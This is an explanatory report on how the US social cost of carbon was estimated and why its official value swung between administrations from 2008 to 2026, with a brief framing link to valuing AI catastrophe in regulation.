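# Political swings in the US social cost of carbon, and what they show about official valuations of AI catastrophe

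## What the social cost of carbon is and how US agencies use it

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is an estimate, in dollars, of the net harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. It includes the ton's effects far into the future on crops, health, flooded property and much else, minus any gains such as lower heating bills, all converted to present value. US federal agencies have regularly used SCC figures since 2008 to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits.

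The official US social cost of carbon (SCC) was about $50 a ton under President Obama, fell to between $1 and $7 in the first Trump administration, and rose to $51 and then $190 under President Biden. Since 2025 the government has had no common figure. New evidence explains some of these changes. The rest came from decisions about whose losses to count and how heavily to discount the future, and the two causes are easy to confuse. A government that wanted to weigh rules on advanced AI in the same way would need a monetary value for an AI catastrophe, and the SCC is probably the best-documented case of how such a value changes between administrations.

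### Harm per extra ton

The SCC measures marginal harm, meaning the harm from one extra ton given everything else the world emits. Because this can differ from the average harm per ton, multiplying the SCC by the world's emissions does not give the total cost of climate change. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (IWG) was the federal group that set government-wide figures from 2009 to 2017 and again from 2021 to 2025. Its *Technical Support Document* (2010) presents the SCC for use with rules that have a small effect on cumulative global emissions, where it is reasonable to treat every avoided ton as worth the same. The IWG expected most federal rules to be this small, and left open whether the SCC was appropriate for policies large enough to change the path of global emissions.

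The value also depends on when the ton is emitted. The *Technical Support Document* (2021) from the same working group, by then renamed the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases, puts the harm at $51 for a ton emitted in 2020, $62 for one emitted in 2030 and $85 for one emitted in 2050. Later tons do more harm because the climate has already warmed further by the time they are emitted.

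US agencies use the SCC only in the calculations they do when they write rules, so nobody pays it. A legislature could set a carbon tax equal to it, and economists often recommend something close to that. The SCC measures the damage from emissions, not the cost of cutting them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, draws this contrast in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). France and the United Kingdom first picked an emissions target and then valued carbon at the cost of the last ton they would have to cut to reach it. That value depends on the target and on the price of clean technology, so with the target fixed, it would stay the same even if climate damage turned out to be twice as bad.

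### The four steps of an estimate

Economists estimate the SCC with an integrated assessment model, which links emissions, warming, economic damage and discounting. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done most of the government's calculations, and its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) divides the work into four modules.

The analysts first project population, income and emissions, as far as the year 2300 in the official estimates. A climate module then converts the emissions into concentrations of gas in the atmosphere, and the concentrations into warming. A damage function converts the warming into economic loss, in principle by valuing each harm at what the people who suffer it would pay to avoid it. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013) quotes a result from DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus,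 in which warming of 3.4°C by 2095 costs $12 trillion in that year, or 2.8 percent of world output. Finally, the analysts discount each future year's loss to its value in the year of the emission, reducing it by a yearly percentage called the discount rate.

To isolate the effect of one ton, the analysts run the whole model twice, once as a baseline and once with an added pulse of carbon dioxide in the year of interest. The SCC is the difference in damages between the two runs, discounted and divided by the size of the pulse.

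Many of the inputs are uncertain, so analysts repeat the calculation with values drawn at random from probability distributions. The IWG's 2021 figures rest on 150,000 estimates for each discount rate. At a 3 percent discount rate, the average estimate for a ton emitted in 2020 was $51, and the 95th percentile was $152. Changing only the discount rate moved the average from $14 at 5 percent to $76 at 2.5 percent. Any harm the models omit counts as zero, which is one reason EPA thinks its own figures are probably too low.

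### How the figure enters a rule

A regulatory impact analysis is the study of costs and benefits that a US agency prepares for a major rule. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires this study for "significant" rules, including any that may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. As far as the law permits, an agency may adopt such a rule only after a reasoned finding that its benefits justify its costs. The agency must also consider reasonable alternatives and explain why it prefers its own plan.

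The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews these rules. An agency sends OIRA the draft rule and its analysis before publishing the proposal for public comment, and again before issuing the final version. OIRA still had this role in October 2025, when it shortened its review timetable for deregulatory rules, as the law firm Morgan Lewis describes in *Speeding Up Deregulation*.

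Circular A-4 contains the budget office's instructions for the analysis. Under the 2003 version, agencies should express benefits and costs in dollars where they can, focus on effects within the United States, and use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. They may depart from these instructions if they can justify it. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) compares this version with the 2023 revision, which recommended global estimates of climate harm and a 2 percent discount rate for long-term effects. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to return to the 2003 version for any greenhouse gas estimates.

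The SCC is an official valuation, a money value for a harm, which government bodies are told to use in their analyses. A better-known example is the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the change would prevent one death. US agencies count roughly that sum as a benefit of a rule for each death they expect it to prevent. The value applies to small risks spread over many people, not to the certain death of one person.

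### A rule that avoids ten million tons

Suppose a rule keeps 10 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the air in one year, costs $300 million, and has no other benefits.

| SCC per ton | Climate benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | $70 million | −$230 million |
| $51 | $510 million | +$210 million |
| $190 | $1.9 billion | +$1.6 billion |

The rule fails the cost-benefit test at $7 a ton and passes at $51 and $190, although its engineering and its effect on the atmosphere are the same in every row. It breaks even at $30 a ton, so the rise from $51 to $190 increases its net benefit but doesn't change whether it passes. If the rule cost $1 billion, it would pass only at $190. If it also saved fuel or prevented deaths from soot, those benefits would be counted separately and the carbon value would matter less.

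Real rules avoid emissions over many years. For its 2014 efficiency standards for walk-in coolers and freezers, according to GAO, the Department of Energy multiplied the tons avoided each year by that year's SCC, then discounted the results to the present. If half of the 10 million tons came in 2020 and half in 2030, the first half would be worth $255 million and the second $310 million at the 2021 values. Discounted at 3 percent, the later sum is worth about $231 million in 2020, so the total is $486 million rather than $510 million.

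An agency that assigns no value to carbon leaves the benefits of cutting emissions out of its analysis. EPA has said that ending greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks saves Americans $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, points out that this figure omits every benefit of the standards, and that by one of EPA's own calculations, repealing them could cost billions.

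### The official values, 2008 to 2026

At first, each agency chose its own value. GAO found early values from $0 to $159 for a ton emitted in 2007, some global and some domestic. The IWG's 2010 document records several of these, some without a discount rate, and the group replaced them with common figures. The last row is based on *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, a memorandum to agencies from OIRA's acting head, Clark (2025).

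| Issued | By | Dollars per metric ton of CO2 | Year of emissions | Dollar year | Discount rate | Geographic scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Transportation Department, proposed rule | 7 (range 0 to 14) | 2011 | 2006 | none listed | United States |
| 2008 | EPA, preliminary | 40 and 68 | 2007 | 2006 | about 3% and about 2% | World |
| 2008 | Energy Department, final rule | 0 to 20 | 2007 | 2007 | none listed | United States |
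| 2009 | Transportation Department, final rule | 2 and 33 | 2007 | 2007 | none listed | United States and world |
| 2009 | IWG, interim | 19 (range 5 to 55) | 2007 | 2006 | midpoint of values at about 3% and 5% | World |
| 2010 | IWG | 21 | 2010 | 2007 | 3% | World |
| 2010 | IWG | 26 | 2020 | 2007 | 3% | World |
| 2013, revised 2015 | IWG | 42 | 2020 | 2007 | 3% | World |
| 2017 to 2020 | EPA, also used by other agencies | 7 and 1 | 2020 | 2018 | 3% and 7% | United States |
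| 2021 | IWG, interim | 51 | 2020 | 2020 | 3% | World |
| 2023 | EPA | 190 | 2020 | 2020 | 2% (near-term) | World |
| 2025 to 2026 | No government-wide figure | none | – | – | – | – |

The table gives central values from 2010 on, except in the 2017 to 2020 row, which shows values at both of EPA's discount rates. The IWG published four values for each year and urged agencies to use all of them. EPA's 2023 report also gives values of $120 and $340 alongside its central value of $190.

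### Comparing one figure with another

The Obama-era estimate for a ton emitted in 2020, at a 3 percent discount rate, appears in print as $42 in 2007 dollars, $50 in 2018 dollars and $51 in 2020 dollars. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases says in a footnote that it multiplied its 2016 values by 1.2286 for inflation to get its 2021 values. (Multiplying $42 by that factor gives $51.60, so the group evidently started from an unrounded figure a little under $42.) The increase from $42 to $51 therefore reflects only inflation, not a new finding about the climate or a new policy on how to count harm.

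The same number can also stand for different estimates. Besides the version in 2018 dollars, $50 is the IWG's 2010 value for a ton emitted in 2030 at a 2.5 percent discount rate, and its 2015 value for a ton emitted in 2030 at 3 percent, both in 2007 dollars. Likewise, $7 is the 2010 document's global value for 2020 emissions at 5 percent, and also the first Trump administration's unrelated domestic value.

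The Congressional Research Service quotes $50 from the IWG's 2010 work and $89 from its 2021 work, both for emissions in 2030 at a 2.5 percent discount rate. Inflation takes the $50 to about $61, and the rest of the increase dates from 2013, when the group adopted newer versions of its models. The Service gives the dollar year for each figure, but a hurried reader could still wrongly conclude that the Biden administration raised the estimate by nearly 80 percent.

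Mixing emission years can distort a comparison by about as much. EPA's 2023 values are $190 for emissions in 2020 and $230 for emissions in 2030. The earlier values were $51 and $62, so EPA's are about 3.7 times as high for both years. Comparing EPA's 2030 value with the earlier 2020 value would give 4.5 times instead.

The press has sometimes compared the estimates correctly. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Lowered Cost of Climate Change, GAO Finds* reported a fall from $50 to $7 and noted that both figures used 2018 dollars and a 3 percent discount rate, so they differed only in geographic scope. Comparing $50 with $1 would have mixed the change in scope with a change in discount rate.

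Estimates can also be confused because some authors quote the cost per ton of carbon rather than per ton of carbon dioxide. A ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so the IWG's $51 per ton of carbon dioxide is $187 per ton of carbon. A careless reader could mistake that for EPA's estimate of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide.

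## How the interagency working group set a government-wide figure, 2009 to 2016

Before 2008, federal cost-benefit analyses put no dollar value on cuts in carbon dioxide. Agencies then began choosing their own values, so one agency could assign a substantial value to cutting a ton of carbon dioxide while another assigned none. The Department of Transportation used separate domestic and global values in a single fuel-economy rule, and tested a third, $80, as a check.

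By 2009, a federal appeals court had told the Department of Transportation to include a carbon value in one of its analyses. That year the Obama administration set up the interagency working group (IWG), led jointly by the White House budget office and the Council of Economic Advisers, to give every agency the same carbon values.

### The interim values of 2009

The group first needed figures that agencies could use while it did a fuller study, so it averaged published estimates from three models. This gave $33 for a ton emitted in 2007 at a discount rate of about 3 percent, and $5 at about 5 percent. Adjusting for uncertainty about future interest rates raised these to $55 and $10. The group used $19, the midpoint between $5 and $33, as its central value, although no model had produced that number and it did not correspond to any particular discount rate.

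Agencies used the interim values in several rules, including the proposed standards for cars of model years 2012 to 2016, and invited public comment on the values. The working group, later renamed the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases, replaced them in February 2010.

### Common inputs for three models

The published estimates were hard to compare because modelers had made different assumptions about economic growth, the climate and discounting. For the 2010 values, the IWG ran the three models (DICE, PAGE and FUND) itself, using the same inputs for each.

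One shared input was climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The group considered four probability curves, all with a median of 3°C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5°C. It picked the one that gave the most weight to extreme warming, with a 5 percent chance of more than 7.1°C. The equivalent figures for the other three curves were between 5.2 and 6.0°C. The group chose the 7.1°C curve because it came from a physical account of climate feedbacks, and because 7.1°C was close to the typical equivalent figure in 21 earlier studies.

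The group also took five scenarios for population, income and emissions from a modeling exercise at Stanford University. Four assumed little or no new climate policy, and in the fifth the world cut emissions enough to stabilize greenhouse gases. The IWG found no rigorous way to estimate how likely each scenario was, so it weighted them equally, which amounts to assuming a one-in-five chance of strong global action.

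Finally, the working group set constant discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. It left everything else in the models unchanged, including the damage functions.

Three models, five scenarios and three discount rates gave 45 distributions of the SCC, too many to use in writing a rule. The IWG pooled them with equal weights into one distribution for each rate. For a ton emitted in 2010, the averages in 2007 dollars were $5 at 5 percent, $21 at 3 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent. The group treated $21 as the central value and added a fourth value, $65, the 95th percentile at 3 percent, to represent worse-than-expected damage.

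*Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings* (2011), by Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, three economists who took part in the working group, shows how the new figure could change the result of a rule's cost-benefit analysis. (A journal published a later version as *Developing a Social Cost of Carbon for US Regulatory Analysis* (2013).) The final 2012 to 2016 car standards would cost about $346 billion in technology and bring $278 billion in benefits apart from carbon, a net loss of $68 billion. Adding $177 billion for avoided emissions turned this into a net gain of $108 billion. A carbon value about 40 percent as large would have been enough to break even. But the comparison omits more than $1.5 trillion in fuel savings, because economists disagree about how far car buyers already take these into account. With the fuel savings included, the standards' benefits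 exceed their costs at any carbon value.

### How DICE, PAGE and FUND differ

DICE, William Nordhaus's model, treats the world as one economy in which damage rises with the square of the temperature increase. Damage in one year also reduces investment, which makes later years poorer and raises the model's SCC by about 25 percent. DICE includes catastrophes as an expected loss, which Nordhaus took from a survey of experts.

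Chris Hope developed PAGE in 1991 for European policymakers. It divides the world into eight regions and treats how steeply damage rises with warming as uncertain, from proportionally to as fast as the cube of warming. Past a threshold temperature, each run also has a growing chance of a "discontinuity", a sudden and very large loss.

Richard Tol's FUND, from the early 1990s, is the most detailed of the three models. It calculates eight kinds of impact separately for sixteen regions, but does not include catastrophes. In the model, damage depends on how fast the climate warms as well as how far, and people become less vulnerable as they get richer. Extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow, and milder winters reduce heating costs. With Tol's default settings, the world as a whole gains from warming of up to about 3°C.

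The table averages each model's results over the five scenarios, for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars.

| Model | 5% | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9 | $28 | $42 |
| PAGE | $7 | $30 | $49 |
| FUND | −$1 | $6 | $14 |
| Average of the three | $5 | $21 | $35 |

At a 3 percent discount rate, two of the models estimate the SCC at near $30 and the third at $6, so none is close to the $21 average. At 5 percent, FUND implies that an extra ton does slight net good. The modelers disagreed about whether moderate warming harms the world economy at all, and the average hides that disagreement. Equal weighting is a reasonable choice for officials who have no grounds to prefer one model, but the result depends heavily on which models they include. The central value would have been about $29 without FUND and $17 without PAGE.

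Individual runs also vary widely around the average. At a 3 percent discount rate, half of the 150,000 runs fell between $4 and $28, with a median of $14, and one in twenty came out at −$9 or lower. The mean is well above the median because a minority of runs produce very large damage.

The scenario with by far the highest emissions gave the lowest SCC in both DICE and PAGE at a 3 percent discount rate. It also had the smallest world economy in 2100, and because these models count damage as a share of income, the same percentage loss is worth fewer dollars in a poorer world. More generally, Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge that the results are "highly dependent on a series of assumptions that cannot easily be verified."

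### The 2013 update

The IWG had aimed to revisit its values within two years, or when substantially updated models became available. By 2013 all three models had new versions in the academic literature. The group reran its calculation with these versions but kept the same discount rates, scenarios and climate sensitivity curve. The central value for a ton emitted in 2020 rose more than 60 percent, from $26 to $43 in 2007 dollars. The value for a ton emitted in 2010 rose about 50 percent, from $21 to $32.

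The officials had changed none of their own assumptions, so the whole increase came from the models. This makes 2013 a good example of a research-driven change. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases lists a mixed set of model revisions.

Nordhaus updated the carbon cycle in DICE to match a newer climate model. The ocean now absorbed less carbon, which left more in the air and raised the SCC. He also added explicit damage from rising seas and recalibrated the rest of the damage function. Together, these two changes slightly lowered the IWG's estimates.

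The largest revision to FUND capped the heating savings from milder winters at twice the savings from the first degree of warming. In some runs of the old version, those savings could grow without limit as the world warmed. Temperatures in the new version also responded faster to greenhouse gases, so the same damage arrived earlier and was discounted less. Both changes raised the estimated social cost of carbon, while a new formula for coastal land loss lowered it.

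Hope's PAGE model changed the most. The new version no longer allowed for large gains from warming in Eastern Europe, lowered the temperature at which a discontinuity could occur, and increased the loss if one did. It also assumed that adaptation would be slower and less effective. After 20 years, adaptation in the old version removed 50 to 90 percent of economic damage from warming of up to 2°C. In the new version, it still removed all damage from the first degree, but only 15 to 30 percent of the damage between 1 and 2°C. Hope estimated that the changes to adaptation raised PAGE's SCC by about 30 percent.

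At a 3 percent discount rate, the new versions of DICE, PAGE and FUND gave $38, $71 and $19 for a ton emitted in 2020. The 2010 document gives results by model only for emissions in 2010, but if each model's value grew over the decade at the same rate as the average, the old versions would have given about $35, $37 and $7. On this rough calculation, PAGE accounts for around two-thirds of the increase in the official figure.

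Research drove the 2013 rise in the sense that no official chose it, but new measurements did not account for all of it. The ocean carbon update rests on better climate science, and the heating cap fixed an implausible formula. But there is little data on how well people will adapt to a warmer world, and on that question the US figure changed because one economist had changed his mind. With the models weighted equally, a large revision to any one of them directly changed the official value.

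The update also contained mistakes. In November 2013 the IWG corrected a coding error in FUND's treatment of coastal land, and admitted it had run FUND with the wrong climate sensitivity curve. Most values changed by a dollar or less. Another small correction in July 2015 brought the central value for 2020 down to $42.

### Complaints about secrecy and discount rates

Most people learned of the increase from a Department of Energy rule on the standby power of microwave ovens. BusinessWeek's *Carbon-Cost Change Seen by Republicans as Adding to U.S. Prices* (2013) reported that the value for a ton emitted in 2015 had risen from $23.80 to $38. At a House hearing that July, Republican congressman James Lankford objected that "Americans did not have large-scale input on this." The Landmark Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, petitioned the department to reconsider the rule, and, according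 to Inter Press Service, the group called the new value "unannounced" and "improperly altered". The Department of Energy (2013) denied the petition in December.

By then officials had begun to ask for comments. In August the department proposed standards for lamp fixtures that used the new values, and a law firm's newsletter, *Multiple Opportunities for Industry Input on Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), told companies they could comment. In late November, about six months after the IWG had released the numbers, the budget office invited comments on the whole method. The office received 140 distinct submissions and more than 39,000 form letters, which supported the increase, according to the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Response to Comments* (2015).

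The administration thought the charge of secrecy was unfair. EPA's administrator, Gina McCarthy, told critics that "we didn't change any inputs to those models" (ExchangeMonitor, 2014). The IWG pointed out that agencies had used its values in 34 proposed rules, all open to comment, and that some commenters had urged it to adopt the newer models. This is a fair answer to the claim that the public never had a say, but not to the complaint about timing, because nobody outside the government could comment on the new numbers before they appeared in a finished rule.

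Many of the submissions concerned the models. Some quoted the economist Robert Pindyck to argue that the damage functions had no real basis in theory or data. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (IWG) replied that DICE, PAGE and FUND were the most widely used and cited models of their kind. Their wide use shows that the choice was conventional, but it is weak evidence that the damage functions are right. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2014), a free-market group, objected that the IWG had ignored the harm that climate policy does to consumers and the economy. But a regulatory impact analysis already counts a rule's costs, so including them in the SCC would count them twice.

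The dispute over discount rates had more substance. Circular A-4 told agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent, but the IWG left out 7. The Institute for Energy Research, another critic of climate regulation, argued that the IWG omitted it because a 7 percent rate would have made the SCC too low to justify aggressive rules. The IWG said it did so because 7 percent measures the return on private capital, whereas the models express damage as lost consumption, for which the circular recommends 3 percent. The IWG's highest rate, 5 percent, approximates the after-tax return on risky investments. Its reasoning is respectable, and it said openly that it was adapting the circular's approach. Still, the critics were right that it had departed from the standard instructions, which raised the range of values that agencies saw.

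### The 2014 audit and the last revisions

Members of Congress who called the process "a black box" asked GAO to investigate. GAO's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014) describes the working group as an informal body of six agencies and six White House offices that made its main decisions by consensus. EPA staff ran the models, sometimes with help from their developers. No rule required such a group to record its proceedings, but participants told GAO that the published technical document covered every major issue they had discussed.

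GAO's review makes hidden manipulation of the figures look less likely, but Inside Climate News' *Government Auditors Say ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Is by the Book* was too generous in presenting it as a vindication. GAO made no recommendations and did not evaluate the quality of the group's approach, and it relied heavily on interviews with about 20 people involved in the work. An outsider could check the group's final choices and its reasons for them, but had no record of who had argued for what.

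The IWG answered its critics in July 2015. It kept its method and said it would ask the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to improve the next update. The Academies gave their advice in January 2017.

In August 2016 the working group issued its last revision under President Obama, along with an addendum on methane and nitrous oxide. The group had wanted values for other greenhouse gases since 2010. Agencies could not simply convert methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, because methane leaves the atmosphere much sooner, so its harm comes earlier and discounting reduces it less. The central value for carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 stayed at $42 in 2007 dollars and was still in force when President Trump took office.

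## Counting global or only domestic harm: the sevenfold cut of 2017

In 2017, unlike in 2013, officials kept the models and changed the assumptions. At a 3 percent discount rate, the estimated social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 fell from $50 to $7 (in 2018 dollars), although nobody had found that a ton did less harm.

### The order of March 2017

The change began when President Trump signed *Executive Order 13783* on March 28, 2017. The order directed EPA to review the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's emissions limits for existing power plants. It also disbanded the IWG and withdrew six documents the group had issued between 2010 and August 2016, "as no longer representative of governmental policy." From that day, agencies that put a dollar value on greenhouse gases had to follow Circular A-4 of 2003, to the extent the law allowed. The order specifically required this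 for the treatment of domestic versus international impacts and for discount rates.

The order contained no new figure and no argument that the old ones were wrong. It did not forbid global estimates either. The circular focuses on domestic effects but lets an agency report effects abroad separately, and budget office staff told GAO that this gave agencies broad latitude to present global effects beside the domestic ones.

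EPA had run the models for the IWG, so it also produced the replacement values. It published them that October in its analysis for the proposed repeal of the Clean Power Plan (EPA 2017). EPA called them interim values, for use until someone developed a better domestic estimate that drew on the National Academies' advice, but nobody did. In 2020 GAO found that no federal body was responsible for acting on that advice. It recommended that the budget office name one, but the office did not comment.

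### Separating scope from discounting

EPA used the same versions of DICE, PAGE and FUND as the IWG, with the same climate sensitivity curve, five scenarios and equal weights. Its two changes were to count only damage within the United States and to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent instead of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. Both sets of rates include 3 percent, so a comparison at that rate shows the effect of excluding damage abroad alone. GAO made this comparison in 2018 dollars.

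| Year of emissions | Harm to the world | Harm within the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 | $7 |
| 2030 | $60 | $8 |
| 2040 | $72 | $9 |
| 2050 | $82 | $11 |

EPA also used its own model runs to calculate global values for a supplementary analysis. At a 3 percent discount rate, these were $55 to $66 for emissions between 2025 and 2035, the same as the IWG's. Since the global values match, nothing else in the calculation had changed, and the whole sevenfold cut came from counting only domestic harm. Only EPA's lower value, about $1, also reflects the 7 percent discount rate.

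Many accounts don't separate the effect of counting only domestic harm from that of changing the discount rate. In the Washington Post, Mooney reported a fall from $45 to between $1 and $6, which he attributed "in significant part" to scope. *Casey Wichman on Global versus Domestic Benefits in Assessing US Climate Action*, from the Washington think tank Resources for the Future, also lists both causes, but adds that counting only domestic harm cuts the figure by as much as 86 percent. Greenstone (2019), who had helped set the earlier figure, testified that the range of $1 to $7 came from "two faulty sets of assumptions." Even the summary of GAO's report names both changes just before it gives the sevenfold fall. These accounts fairly describe the full range, but the discount rate played no part in the fall to $7, so someone who accepts a 3 percent rate can object to that figure only by arguing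 about whose losses count.

### How EPA extracted an American share

FUND and PAGE each have a separate region for the United States, so EPA ran both models and counted only the damage in that region. DICE has no regions, so EPA took 10 percent of DICE's global result, a share drawn from a regional version of the model that Nordhaus had built. Averaged over the three models, the US value was about 14 percent of the global value at a 3 percent discount rate and 19 percent at a 7 percent rate.

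Other methods give different shares. A common shortcut is to assume that a country suffers damage in proportion to its share of world income. The Mercatus Center's *Why Conservatives and Libertarians Should Think Globally about Environmental Policy* cites an estimate of 7 to 23 percent for the United States. Applying that range to the $50 figure gives a domestic value of $3.50 to $11.50.

A deeper problem is that Circular A-4 refers to effects on US citizens and residents, whereas EPA's figures for the American share cover only the direct impacts of climate change inside US borders. If a flood destroys an American-owned factory in Asia, Americans lose money, but EPA's estimate leaves out the loss.

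The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) notes that damage abroad could also reach the United States through migration, economic and political destabilization, and weaker economies among its trading partners. The Academies concluded that a better domestic estimate was "feasible in principle," but the existing models focused on global totals and did not include all the relevant interactions between regions. The Academies added that a proper estimate would have to consider other countries' actions, since US emissions cuts might influence them. EPA quoted this conclusion in its own analysis but still used the models.

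These omissions probably make $7 too low as a measure of harm to Americans, although some could have the opposite effect. American farmers, for example, could gain when harvests fail elsewhere. Correcting the omissions would probably not close the gap with the global figure of $50. Even if indirect losses were as large as all the direct damage in the models, the domestic value would be only $14.

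EPA also counted foreign effects unevenly, which favored repeal. The agency acknowledged that some of the savings from ending the Clean Power Plan would go to foreign owners of the affected companies, but it kept those savings in its main totals. It reported the climate losses that repeal would cause abroad only in an appendix.

### The effect on particular rules

EPA estimated that one version of the Clean Power Plan would have reduced power plants' carbon dioxide emissions by 415 million short tons in 2030. At a 3 percent discount rate, and in 2011 dollars, it valued this reduction at $2.7 billion counting only harm in the United States and $20 billion counting harm worldwide. The plan would have cost $8.4 billion that year, after subtracting savings on electricity generation. If climate benefits are the only benefits counted, repeal would bring a net gain of about $6 billion using the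 domestic figure and a net loss of about $12 billion using the global one.

EPA also estimated that in 2030 the plan would prevent between 1,400 and 3,200 early deaths among adults from fine particles in the air. At about $10 million a death, preventing even 1,400 is worth more than the plan's net cost, so with these health benefits included, the plan's benefits exceed its costs whichever carbon value an analyst uses. But EPA also presented results that assume particles do no harm below certain concentrations. That assumption shrinks the health benefits, so whether the plan's benefits exceed its costs depends more on the carbon value.

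The change of scope was decisive for some rules. Resources for the Future's *Hazy Treatment of Health Benefits* gives the example of a methane rule, where switching to a domestic figure was enough to make the net benefit of repeal positive. The Bureau of Land Management used EPA's methane values when it rescinded parts of a 2016 rule on wasted gas, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used the carbon values when it proposed looser car standards in 2018. EPA also showed results for its own rules using global damage. According to GAO, the other two agencies did not, and budget office staff saw no general conflict between these differences in practice and the circular.

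Greenstone told Mooney that officials had first decided to repeal the Clean Power Plan and then "did whatever was necessary to make the numbers work." This is plausible, because the executive order called for the review of the plan and the change of method together. Still, several economists had argued for a domestic figure years before President Trump took office, and their arguments do not depend on his motives.

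### The case for domestic scope

Cost-benefit analysts use "standing" for the question of whose gains and losses count. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, argue that analysts cannot settle this question with economic method and should look to law and established practice. US agencies normally count benefits to the political community whose members bear the cost.

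Gayer and Viscusi compare this to a state that could clean up a river flowing into its neighbor. The state's residents would pay for the cleanup, but some of the benefit would go to people downstream. An analyst working for the state would normally count only the benefit to its own residents, so the state would clean up less than is best for the nation. The federal government can correct this with a matching grant, which lowers the state's cost. But no other government offers the United States a grant for cutting its emissions, and without one, Gayer and Viscusi say, the standard approach would ignore benefits to other countries.

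They find the same domestic focus in US law and policy. President Clinton's order on regulatory analysis, still in force, calls for a system that serves "the American people." The stated purpose of the Clean Air Act is to protect "the Nation's air resources." After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, economists who estimated the public's losses surveyed the effects on Americans and did not ask whether Canadians or Japanese people also felt worse off. Also in 1989, EPA left the costs to Canada out of its analysis of a ban on asbestos products. The asbestos case matters because the US rule imposed losses on foreigners, and an agency that counts foreigners' gains from a US rule should presumably count their losses too.

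This is good evidence of what agencies usually did, but weaker evidence that they had to do it. Gayer and Viscusi accept that the Clean Air Act does not prohibit a global figure. The usual practice also developed around rules with mostly domestic effects. In a footnote, EPA traced the domestic approach to the idea that a government's authority extends only to its own residents, who have consented to shared rules, and to an assumption that most domestic policies have negligible effects on people elsewhere. That assumption is false for carbon dioxide, since EPA itself estimated that about 86 percent of the measured harm falls abroad at a 3 percent discount rate, which leaves only the argument from consent.

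Fraas and Lutter (2016), in *Should the Federal Regulatory Agencies Report Benefits to Americans*, argue for reporting domestic benefits on grounds of accountability. In their letter to the National Academies, which Gayer, Viscusi and three others also signed, they call it "irregular at best" to impose large costs on Americans because of benefits to foreigners. They allow exceptions if Americans want to help people abroad or if US cuts might persuade other governments to do more, but they argue that an agency should state either motive openly. They would have agencies report domestic benefits first and global benefits on a separate line. An agency that expected other countries to respond would model those foreign cuts as a scenario and estimate "leakage," the emissions that move abroad when US rules push industry there.

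On this view, the IWG was wrong to report only a global figure, and some agencies were wrong to leave that figure out altogether after 2017. The letter's proposal is hard to fault as a rule for reporting. But it doesn't specify which figure should determine whether a regulation goes ahead when the domestic and global figures lead to different conclusions, as they often will for carbon rules.

### The case for global scope

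The IWG used a global figure mainly because a ton of carbon dioxide does damage around the world wherever it is emitted, and because the United States cannot solve the problem alone. The group also had a practical reason, which was that the literature contained few estimates for single countries. It knew it was departing from past practice.

*Social Cost of Carbon: Global Duty* (Guivarch, Méjean and colleagues, 2016), a reply to a version of the Fraas letter in the journal Science, compares climate policy to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a world of ten identical countries, a ton of carbon dioxide might do $5 of harm in each country, or $50 in total, and cost any country $20 to avoid. A country that counts only its own losses would refuse to pay $20 to save itself $5. But if all ten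 countries avoid a ton, each pays $20 and gains $50.

In this example the ten national figures add up to the full $50, but regulators compare the cost of each ton with only one of them. Real national figures may also add up to less than the global total, because a loss that passes from one country to another through trade, migration or conflict may not appear in any country's estimate if each counts only direct damage inside its own borders.

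Some economists consider the global figure correct, and Maximilian Auffhammer calls it "the economically correct number" in a report on the 2018 car proposal. It is correct for a regulator that aims to make the world as a whole as well off as possible, but economics does not show that a US agency has this aim. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014) defends EPA's use of a global figure, yet agrees with the law professors Eric Posner and Jonathan Masur that the choice is a policy decision, not a matter of economic method. Gayer and Viscusi also hold this view.

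In the prisoner's dilemma, ten countries do better if they all count global harm, but a country that does so alone pays $20 and gets back $5. The self-interested case for a global US figure therefore depends on other countries cutting emissions more if the United States does. Greenstone makes a claim of this kind when he says that ignoring foreign damage discourages other countries from cuts that would benefit Americans.

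Concern for others is another reason to use a global figure. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Costs of Carbon Emissions* observes that Americans may care about people abroad, and that the same sort of altruism already underlies counting benefits to people in the future. This is a problem for the argument from accountability, because much of the harm in any SCC falls on people not yet born, who have not consented to today's rules and will never pay for them. A defender of domestic scope can answer that future Americans belong to the same political community as the people who pay. That is a reason to favor them over foreigners, but it is based on loyalty rather than on who bears the cost.

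### One ton with 90 percent of its harm abroad

Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $50 of harm worldwide, $5 of it to Americans, and a US rule would prevent that emission at a cost of $20. The rule has a net benefit of $30 if the government counts global harm, but a net cost of $15 if it counts only domestic harm.

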